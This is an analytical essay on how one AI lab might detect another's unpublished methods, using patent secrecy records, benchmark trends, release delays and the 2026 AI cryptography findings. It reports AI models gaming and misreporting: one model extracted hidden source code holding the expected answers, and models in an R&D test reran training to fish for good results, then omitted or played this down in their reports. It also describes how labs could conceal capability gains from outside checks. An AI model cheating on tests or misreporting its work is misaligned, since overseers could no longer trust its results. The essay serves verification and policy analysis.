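In *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video, Hansen (2026) reports that 6,543 patent secrecy orders were in effect in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors that year.

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024 to 356, a far larger rise than chance could explain. The Navy sponsored 168 of them, the Air Force 113 and the National Security Agency only two. Orders on already classified material rose from eight to 94. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor, so the increase is poor evidence that AI companies were filing patent applications for dangerous discoveries. It could reflect more military research, or officials working through a backlog. The counts aren't broken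 down by subject, so an outsider can see that agencies are withholding more inventions but not what those inventions are.

The private-inventor column shows how the chance calculation can mislead. Orders average about 15 a year. If they arrived independently at that rate, a year with none or only one would be almost impossible, yet both occurred within three years. An analyst who applied the simple formula would have reported a dramatic change in 2022 and another in 2024, but officials may issue these orders in batches or may have changed how they classify them.

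A secrecy order is also an unlikely explanation for any particular missing patent. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. Hansen had never had a client receive one in over 25 years of practice. The orders also apply only to inventors who file applications.

Secrecy orders may also come too late. Since 2013 American patents have gone to the first inventor to file rather than the first to invent, but an inventor can still publish first and apply within a year. Nestor argues that the accompanying rules weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions for earlier disclosure, particularly abroad. If AI researchers post a paper in the spring and apply for a patent in the autumn, their work is already public when an official reads the application.

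### How wartime secrecy changed the patent record

The best evidence on missing patents comes from the Second World War, when secrecy orders were common and the government lifted nearly all of them at once. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) estimates that the patent office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, and identifies 8,475 of them from the records of three agencies. The subjects included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials.

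A foreign analyst who counted all American patents would have had a hard time noticing that some applications had been made secret. By 1943 total filings had fallen by nearly half, because companies had moved people and materials into war production. For every 100 applications filed per month before the war, about 50 were filed in 1943, and at the average wartime rate two of those were made secret. An outsider who knew about all of the other 48 would have found 52 missing, only two of them because of secrecy.

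Counting by subject would have worked much better. In the classes they guarded most closely, including nuclear reactions, cryptography and radar, officials made more than half of applications secret at the height of the war. If filings in those classes also halved, fewer than 25 open applications would have remained for every 100 filed before the drop, compared with 48 across the whole system. The difference would have taken time to appear, because the office then published only granted patents, and a grant normally took about two and a half years. But officials began in 1940 with patents that were ready to issue, so some patents in the most sensitive subjects went missing almost immediately.

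Gross tested whether the contents of secret patents leaked by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. "Radar", for example, first appeared in an application filed in March 1942. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than the other stems in the text of open patents or in books scanned by Google. When the government lifted the secrecy orders in 1945, the use of stems from secret patents jumped in both. The orders therefore seem to have kept the technology out of public view, though a test of vocabulary can't show whether foreign governments noticed the missing patents.

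New products were missing from the public record too. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms from wartime patents. A given catalogue contained about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. An outsider who noticed that a chemical company's patents and new products were missing from the same field would have had more reason for suspicion than either gap gave alone.

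The orders also caused gaps that outlasted them. Companies that had received many were more likely to stop patenting in the affected subjects, and the effect persisted until at least 1960. An analyst who saw one of these companies file nothing on a sensitive subject in 1955 might have mistaken its move to safer subjects for a secret project. Gross had more than 75 years of hindsight and many of the government's own records, but couldn't be certain whether such companies had stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. The effect was strongest among small firms, which suggests that they did cut their research, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrecy.

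Most of the gap eventually closed. Of the secret applications Gross identified that later became patents, 93 per cent had been granted by 1950 and 99 per cent by 1960. Two on cryptography were not granted until 2000. Historians can use such late grants to reconstruct what was missing, but the grants would not have helped a rival at the time.

### Why AI labs often choose trade secrecy

A trade secret has no filing date, expiry date or public record. The law protects its owner against theft and breach of contract, but not against a rival who finds the same thing independently. Secrecy would protect a drug poorly, since competitors can analyse a pill. A training method is easier to keep secret because it stays inside the company's data centres, and the model's users usually can't work out how the company trained it.

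For the same reason, a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. If A patented its method, B could read the published application, use the method in private and sell the resulting model. A would have to prove what B had done on its own computers. Patents also take years to obtain, while a method can be out of date within months, and courts have made it difficult to patent software that amounts to an abstract idea or a piece of mathematics. Reportedly, nobody pays Google for its patents on the architecture behind modern language models, which gives other developers little encouragement to seek patents.

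If A keeps a method as a trade secret, B might discover it later and patent it, because American patents go to the first to file. A could prevent that by publishing, but then every competitor would have the method. A could also file and ask for confidentiality, which would give it a dated claim without immediately telling rivals, somewhat as Leo Szilard's secret British patent did. A lab's choice depends on how easily customers could copy the invention. A lab is more likely to patent a chip design or a visible product feature than the recipe for a training run, so its patents tend to reveal least about the work that would most worry B.

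### What filings can show, and how a lab could mislead

| What an outsider sees | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A published application | The applicant had the idea, and could describe it, by the filing date | The method may work badly, or the applicant may never have used it |
| No application | Almost nothing | No discovery, trade secrecy, a recent filing, a withdrawn or confidential one, or a secrecy order |
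| A sudden fall in filings | Something changed, usually at least 18 months earlier | A new preference for trade secrecy, departing staff or a smaller legal budget |
| A sudden rise in filings | More interest in the subject, or in patents | A newly bought company, a bonus for inventors, or filings meant to mislead |

A patent application is most useful as evidence of withholding when no paper accompanies it. If B finds that A applied in April 2026 for a patent on a method that A has never mentioned elsewhere, B learns that A was withholding the method and roughly when the withholding began. A granted patent with no earlier published application also shows that its owner withheld something. A fall in filings is much weaker evidence unless it affects only one subject, several of the company's known specialists stop appearing as inventors, and the company's other applications continue as before.

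A company that knows others are counting its patent applications can replace the ones it withholds. Suppose A normally files ten applications a year on training methods and wants to keep five discoveries secret. If it files five fewer, B may notice, because a drop that large happens by chance only about 7 per cent of the time. If A replaces those five with harmless applications, the count stays at ten. To notice, B would have to read the applications and judge that their quality had declined.

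Bulk filing can hide missing patent applications. If A files 200 applications a year, its total will vary by about 14 in an ordinary year, so B can't tell from the total that five are missing. B is also unlikely to read all 200 closely. Some companies file in bulk to have patents to bargain with when a competitor sues them, so B couldn't assume that A was trying to hide anything.

Decoys can also create a false alarm. A might file several applications on research it doesn't intend to pursue, so that B spends money trying to catch up. If the two labs had a pact to abstain from that research, the decoys could persuade B that A had broken it. B can look for signs that A values an application, such as filings in many countries, renewal fees and the names of A's best researchers. Faking these signs costs A more than a single filing, but much less than the training run it may be trying to conceal.

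The same trick works with papers, and it takes less effort than it used to. Fission physicists would have had to take time from their secret work to write harmless papers, but a language model can now draft most of one. Suppose B suspects a breach whenever a group that averages four papers a year publishes none for a year. B will always suspect a cheating group that stops publishing, but it will suspect one that keeps publishing harmless papers at the old rate only 1.8 per cent of the time, as often as it suspects an honest group. Cheating this way doesn't raise A's risk of punishment, so B can't deter it by counting papers.

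## Sudden gains in capability as evidence of unpublished work

A lab that has stopped publishing can fill the gap with harmless papers, but it can't fake a better model. If lab A releases a system that is far stronger than expected, lab B may suspect that A has found something it hasn't published.

To test the suspicion, B fits a trend to earlier models' scores and measures how far A's new model lies above it. B then subtracts whatever A could have gained from more computing power, better data, copying other models or tuning to the test, and attributes the rest to unpublished methods. Because B doesn't measure those methods directly, a mistake in any earlier step carries into the estimate.

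### Putting models on one scale

B first needs a way to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in June 2026 combined 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

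1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results, without using release dates or computing power. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

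But a model's lead over the last record can overstate how far it is above the trend, because the trend kept rising after Astra came out. Suppose Astra was on the trend and Fable 5.2 followed two months later. The trend would have reached 171.3, so Fable 5.2 would be 2.7 points above it. If the gap between the releases had been four months, Fable 5.2 would be almost on the trend.

The record score also rises in steps. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If a new record comes every three months on a trend of 14 points a year, the average step is 3.5 points. A five-point step is larger than average, but not by enough to need a special explanation.

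### Telling a gain from ordinary variation

Epoch AI reports each model's score as the mean of a range of plausible values, with an interval that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true score. The width of that interval determines whether 174 is really different from 169, and the table gives the chances for three possible widths. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that Astra marks the trend as above.

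| 90% interval around each score | Chance that Fable 5.2 is really ahead of Astra | Chance that it is really above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points either side | 99.8% | 94% |
| 3 points either side | 97% | 85% |
| 5 points either side | 88% | 73% |

B could be fairly confident that Fable 5.2 is the better model and still be unsure that it exceeded the trend. The errors in the two models' scores probably aren't independent, since the models share many tests, and any shared errors would partly cancel when B compares the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the index that lets users compare models directly, which is better than comparing two intervals by eye.

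Other sources of error make the gain look larger than it is. A record holder is the model with the highest measured score, so luck has probably raised that score. If four equally capable models each had an interval of three points either side, the highest of their scores would on average be about 1.9 points too high.

The strongest models are also hard to tell apart because they get nearly everything right. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, when a model's capability score rises from 169 to 174, its expected score on the first benchmark rises from about 87 to 91 per cent, but its expected score on the second rises by less than half a percentage point. A few badly written questions could cancel out that smaller gain. To limit the problem, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores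 fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

A model's score can change without any change to the model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166. The score later rose to 169, a difference of more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. Epoch updates the index as new results arrive and has changed its statistical method, and either could shift a score.

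Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If a secret method produced Fable 5.2's score, OpenAI either had that method too or didn't need it. On this evidence, B couldn't tell Fable 5.2's gain from ordinary variation.

B can also go wrong by fitting the wrong trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the index rose about half as fast before mid-2024 as it has since. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend to November 2026 would have predicted a record about 15 points too low, and would have been suspicious of almost every leading model since the trend changed.

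*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a test for sudden accelerations. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of the paper that the test assumes progress speeds up at a single point, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. A lab that started using its secret methods one at a time would produce a gradual acceleration.

A deeper objection is that a point on the index has no fixed meaning. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. If going from 169 to 174 takes much less work than going from 130 to 135 did, "four months of trend" only roughly describes the lead.

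### Subtracting the ordinary explanations

Suppose B is nonetheless convinced that A's model is 2.7 points above the trend. B must then subtract the effects of other causes without subtracting any of them twice. The trend of 14 points a year already includes the effects of the industry's usual growth in computing power and data, so B should subtract only the effects of what A had beyond that growth.

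For example, suppose that every doubling of the computing power used for training adds two points (an invented figure). If A used the usual amount, all 2.7 points remain unexplained. If A used twice as much, 0.7 remain, and if it used four times as much, A did worse than expected. So B can't conclude more without knowing how much computing power A used, which requires other evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity use.

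B might try to infer the amount from the model itself. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 40 on its test of knowledge and hallucination, seven points above the previous leader. Among models whose weights are public, accuracy on this test rises with size, so the company suggested that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. That is a sensible guess, but a secret method that helped a model remember facts would have the same effect on the score. B would then attribute the gain to size and subtract the effect of the secret method it was trying to detect.

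Copying is easier to deal with when the lab already holds the record. Training a model on a better model's answers may let a lab catch up much faster than the trend, but a lab in the lead has no better public model to copy. It may have a better private one, in which case the gain in its public model is weak evidence of the unreleased one.

Tuning to the test is much harder to rule out. Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train on similar problems without developing any new method worth hiding. Models can also cheat. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts, so careful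 analysts could disagree about how far the model is from the trend.

B would benefit from checking the gain on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models' gains may be real but narrower than the scores suggest.

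A lab's capabilities can also jump when it adopts a method that other labs already use. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help write its code, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may just have adopted the same training later. The data are sparse and the argument isn't settled, but on either account Anthropic could have sped up without a method unknown to the rest of the field.

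Even if B got every subtraction right, it would miss steady withholding. Labs have kept methods secret throughout the period the trend covers, so the 14 points a year already include whatever those methods contributed. A lab that withholds the same share of its discoveries every year can stay exactly on the trend. A departure from the trend can show at most that a lab has found or used more than usual.

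### What unreleased models have shown

Outsiders may be able to check what a model produces even when they cannot test the model itself. In November 2026 an internal Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. The paper simplified and strengthened the proof of another internal Anthropic result. In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, under a mathematician's guidance.

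OpenAI has produced comparable results. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that settles how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. OpenAI published the faster method in October and in November added the proof that no method can do better.

A proof of a famous open problem is in one respect better evidence of capability than a benchmark score, because the lab had no existing answer to train on and a computer can check every step. The proof shows the least that the lab's people and machines could do together by the day it appeared. They may have been capable of more, and the lab may have had the proof for months.

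A theorem also doesn't show by itself that the lab has a more capable model than those on sale. B would need to know whether a public model could have found the same proof with as many attempts and as much expert help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that in testing before release, the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Customers could then buy access to these models, so by November an open problem solved by AI was no longer a reliable sign of a hidden system.

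B could test whether public models can solve the problem, but it would have to do so quickly. Once a proof is online, later models may learn it in training, so their success would not show what was possible before. B also could not tell from the theorem how the lab trained the model that found it.

Outsiders see only the results that a lab has decided to show. A lab has much more reason to publish mathematics, which is good publicity and does little harm, than to publish weaknesses in encryption, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government in 2026.

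### The delay before release, and how to hide a gain

B usually dates a model by its release, but A's staff may have been using it long before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so rivals who thought in March that they had just fallen behind had already been behind for about seven months.

For current models, outsiders know mostly what the labs tell them. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted on 4 December that Anthropic had mentioned in a new post an internal model that scored 186.3 on its own version of the Epoch index. Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 less than four weeks earlier, so it had the next model, or an early version of it, within a month of releasing the last one. The post isn't enough to determine how long customers will wait for the new model.

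B can't convert that gap of about seven points into months by dividing by 14. *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Fable 5.2 scores 174 on one version and 179.4 on the other. A reader who replied to Lifland calculated that the internal model was on trend, since a model that kept up the pace of two earlier Anthropic releases would have reached 185 by mid-November. So an unreleased model, even when B can observe it directly, may just be the next model rather than evidence of a new method.

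The same Anthropic post included figures on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Another reader took them as confirmation that two of the company's earlier models came from the same pre-training run. If so, any difference between those two models must come from later stages, which helps explain a gain. But outsiders could infer this only because Anthropic had published the figures.

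A shorter release delay can look like a discovery. Suppose A normally uses each model internally for six months before releasing it, then cuts this to two months to get ahead of a competitor. On a trend of 14 points a year, its next public model will score about 4.7 points higher than expected, nearly all of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra, even though A has found nothing new.

A can hide a discovery by making the opposite change. If the cheap training method adds ten points and A wants to keep it secret, A can use the better model internally and sell a weaker one that lies on the trend. It might later release the gain a couple of points at a time. However good B's index was, B would see only ordinary progress.

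By doing this, A may lose customers to a competitor with a better product, and it still has to pay for training a model that it doesn't sell. The temptation is greatest when the model is valuable inside the lab, for instance because it speeds up A's own research. A government that wants a model for intelligence work may not care about customers. Trend-based detection therefore works best on a commercial lab that needs to sell its gains quickly, and worst on a state programme.

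A can also release a model without releasing all of its abilities. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone but reserves Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of Fable's safeguards, for approved organisations working in cybersecurity and biomedicine. Anthropic is open about this arrangement, but someone who could test only Fable would still see less of what the model can do in those fields. Safeguards can also lower scores on general tests. When Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a hard general exam, refusals and fallbacks affected 9 per cent of the tasks.

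Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model before the public does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI gave it access to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. An evaluator in that position might learn of a hidden gain months before B does and be unable to tell B.

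### What a gain would prove

If B found a gain that nothing else explained, it could conclude that A had withheld something, infer what that was, or conclude that A had broken a pact. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

B should assume that every leading lab has unpublished methods, whether or not the lab's latest model was a surprise. A large unexplained gain gives B a reason to think that one of those methods is important.

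The second conclusion is much harder to reach, as o1 shows. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to teach the model to reason before answering. It didn't publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Outsiders could tell that OpenAI was withholding something, and many researchers guessed at the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

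Two popular guesses about o1 were that it searched through many possible lines of reasoning and that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported trying both ideas without much success and doing better with simple rewards for correct final answers. It published a method that worked, but this didn't prove that OpenAI had used the same one, because two labs can reach similar scores by different methods.

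B might hope to shorten this process by having AI agents rediscover A's method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test that Epoch ran in October 2026. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. The paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a model a single score for each attempt without showing what went wrong. Its method also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, and the model acts as its own teacher.

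Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for that and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even this seems to have come from known methods. Fable 5 made no useful improvement, and Owen's full report (2026) puts its share at 2 per cent.

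Both models' reports made the results look better. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and its working notes show that it knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out entirely. If an agent falsely reports success with public methods, B would conclude that A had no secret.

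Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the paper's method, though its output didn't disclose this, and it still didn't match the original result. Fable 5 didn't match it either, even when Epoch provided the paper. Under a sharing pact, B could likewise fail to match A's result even if A's disclosure were honest.

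The test covered one method and a handful of models, and its results may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR, reports that models' AI research abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. An agent that could reliably rediscover methods would help B find out what A might be hiding. It would also make hiding a method less useful, since B could soon have it anyway.

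A pact to withhold research normally lets A use what it doesn't publish, so a sudden gain in A's capability isn't evidence of a breach. To prove a breach of a pact to share research, B has to show that A promised to disclose the kind of method behind the gain and had the method for longer than the agreed delay. B can't establish either from a benchmark score.

Under a pact to abstain, B has to show that the gain came from forbidden research. A rise in a general index is almost useless as evidence of this, because more chips, better data and many other things can cause it. Suppose that a new record comes every three months and that one legitimate record in four is as large as Fable 5.2's. If B treated every record that large as a breach, it would make about one false accusation a year.

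A sudden gain in the forbidden subject alone would be stronger evidence, since extra computing power tends to improve a model at everything. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's breakdown put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics, a record, but at 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If A had promised not to work on breaking into computer networks and its next model improved sharply at that and nothing else, B would have good reason to ask for an explanation. But A could achieve such a gain by buying specialised data, without doing any forbidden research, and if it had done some, it could hide the gain by blocking the ability before releasing the model.

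## Secret results in cryptography and the conduct of those who knew

A lab can hide a gain by selling a weaker model, but the people who know about the gain still have to decide what to do about their own systems. Someone who learns to pick a common lock will want to replace their own, and the neighbours may notice. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, is a good field for testing this indicator because governments and companies have hidden important results for years, and some later became public.

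### An invention that changed nobody's behaviour

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which governments often sent by courier. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. American university researchers published the idea in 1976, and the best-known system, RSA, followed a year later.

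The researchers who first published public-key cryptography didn't know that staff at GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, had already discovered it. *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026) recounts that James Ellis conceived the idea around 1970, and that in 1973 Clifford Cocks devised what became known as RSA. Malcolm Williamson soon worked out how two strangers could agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this work classified until December 1997, and Ellis died a month before the agency could acknowledge him.

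An observer in 1975 could have concluded almost nothing from GCHQ's behaviour. The agency had no record of publishing such research, so its silence would not have stood out. It also had no urgent reason to change what it did, because public-key cryptography was a new tool that it could safely leave unused. If GCHQ had adopted it widely, someone watching British embassies might have noticed fewer couriers, but the agency made little practical use of it in the 1970s.

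A weakness is harder to ignore than an invention, because someone who finds that a code can be broken has to stop relying on it and may want to warn allies. Outsiders can sometimes see both reactions. The training method that lab A found in the earlier example improves A's model, which A can keep quiet about, but it also reveals a weakness in A's own network, which is easier to break into than A thought. If A suddenly rebuilds its defences, B could notice.

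### The tables in DES

In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Much of its strength comes from eight fixed tables of numbers, called S-boxes. According to Ivezic, IBM's researchers were working on the design in 1974 when they discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for studying how small changes in a message affect its coded form. They chose S-boxes that resisted it and then, at the NSA's request, kept the technique secret.

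The tables were public, and critics could see that the numbers weren't random. They also knew that the NSA had been involved, but IBM didn't explain how it had chosen the numbers. The designers might have strengthened the cipher against an attack that nobody outside knew about, or the NSA might have planted a weakness so that it could read other people's messages. Either would have given the tables an odd structure, so critics couldn't tell from the structure which had happened, and many suspected a planted weakness.

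In the late 1980s Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, which let outsiders test DES's substitution tables. DES resisted the technique far better than the same cipher with randomly chosen tables, which strongly suggested that its designers had known about it. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that they had. The critics were right that IBM was hiding something, but IBM had used that knowledge to make the cipher stronger.

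A Soviet code-breaker who already knew the technique could have run the same test in 1975 and concluded that the Americans knew it too. A rival with the same secret can therefore learn much more from defensive behaviour than the public can. If B has also found the training method, it knows which precautions to look for at A, but otherwise it may see A taking precautions without knowing why.

### Deadlines that came before their reasons

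Changing an organisation's cryptography takes years, so the deadline it sets can show how worried it is. Ivezic calls such behaviour by governments "disclosure in reverse". In 2015 the NSA announced that it would move away from elliptic curves, the mathematics behind much of today's public-key cryptography, although no standard replacements existed yet. It gave quantum computers as the reason, since a powerful enough one could break elliptic-curve cryptography. Outsiders wondered whether the agency also knew of a weakness that an ordinary computer could exploit, and eleven years later they still can't tell.

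Google's behaviour was easier to interpret. It first set itself a 2029 deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In March 2026 it published the estimates that explained the urgency, using a zero-knowledge proof to keep the details secret. An outsider who had inferred from the deadline that Google had worrying unpublished results would have been right.

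An early switch is weaker evidence of secret knowledge when everyone has a reason to hurry. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish the switch by 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a company knows of a secret weakness, and that a company that knows will switch early 60 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent of other companies switch early in a year without an official order, seeing the company do so raises the outsider's estimate to 61 per cent. If an order increases that 2 per cent to 10 per cent, the estimate rises only to 24 per cent.

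### The findings of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies knew something about cryptography that the public didn't. Most of what outsiders know about the sequence of events comes from unnamed sources, so the dates are approximate.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies had been talking privately to the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) says the New York Times then reported that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography since at least October, and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

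The companies also stopped some of their work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, says Anthropic's research on the subject had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, as The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* first reported. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates that instruction to mid-November.

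| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies told officials about their fast progress | From the summer | 6 December |
| Anthropic found a weakness | By October | 3 December, and the month on 7 December |
| Anthropic paused its cryptography research | October | 3 December, and the month on 6 December |
| OpenAI reached a similar result | November | 3 December, and the month on 7 December |
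| OpenAI told researchers to stop | Mid-November | 30 November |
| Google paused its research | November | 6 December |
| US agencies issued a warning | 2 December | 2 December |

Outsiders learned of the first six events because people talked to reporters or showed them an internal message, usually weeks or months later. Watching the companies hadn't revealed any of the six.

### A true rumour with the wrong details

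Some cryptographers were already worried because of public evidence. In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported fears that further advances would lead to new ways of breaking codes. The results made those fears reasonable, but they didn't show that a lab had already found such a method.

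At the end of November a rumour spread that an AI lab, usually said to be Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum codes. They described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and had no practical consequences for current systems. The next day Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the affair a "nothing burger". The US agencies issued their warning on 2 December.

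The rumour was wrong about the details. Faisal relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the findings said that the findings didn't compromise RSA-2048. But the sceptics were also wrong, because they assumed the rumour was about the papers Anthropic had published. The published result was real but harmless, and it provided an innocent explanation for talk of a more serious one, whether or not anybody intended it to.

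Anthropic had also briefed many outside cryptographers on the lattice work, and that secret leaked too. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how one of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and posting it would let Hoskinson prove later that he had known the title. Another person used AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash. This happened in the last days of November, when Anthropic was about to publish the lattice work and a more important secret was still hidden.

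Anyone counting papers would also have been misled into thinking Anthropic was busier than ever. Its cryptography research had reportedly been on hold since October, yet on 30 November the company published more on the subject than most groups do in a year. It may have finished the lattice work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on codes now in use.

Prices were not much help either. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15 per cent on the Monday of the lattice announcement. Bitcoin's price seemed more likely to reveal inside knowledge, because bitcoin relies on elliptic curves and a weakness in them could let thieves forge transactions. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 7 December it had lost over 40 per cent of its value since early September, about 20 per cent of it in the final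 week. But the slide began before the earliest reported date for Anthropic's finding, and the final week's fall came amid public warnings, so the price alone can't show whether anyone with inside knowledge sold early.

### What the official response revealed

In the joint warning of 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that the AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the danger is to government secrets and mostly in the future, but an outsider reading them that evening couldn't tell whether that was the case.

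The NSA's technical guidance was more informative. The agency told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It left the lattice-based standards unchanged and suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA would hardly have done this if it knew of a serious weakness in lattices or large RSA keys, so elliptic curves were the obvious suspect. Filippo Valsorda based his guess about 256-bit elliptic curves on the same guidance. Five days later, the New York Times's sources also pointed to a "weaker version" of elliptic curves and said that exploiting the weakness would not require a quantum computer.

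This case supports drawing inferences from official behaviour, but the evidence was less clear at the time than it looks now. None of the methods the NSA told operators to remove was approved for national security systems, so the agency was partly repeating an existing rule. It also didn't say in the guidance that anyone had broken those methods.

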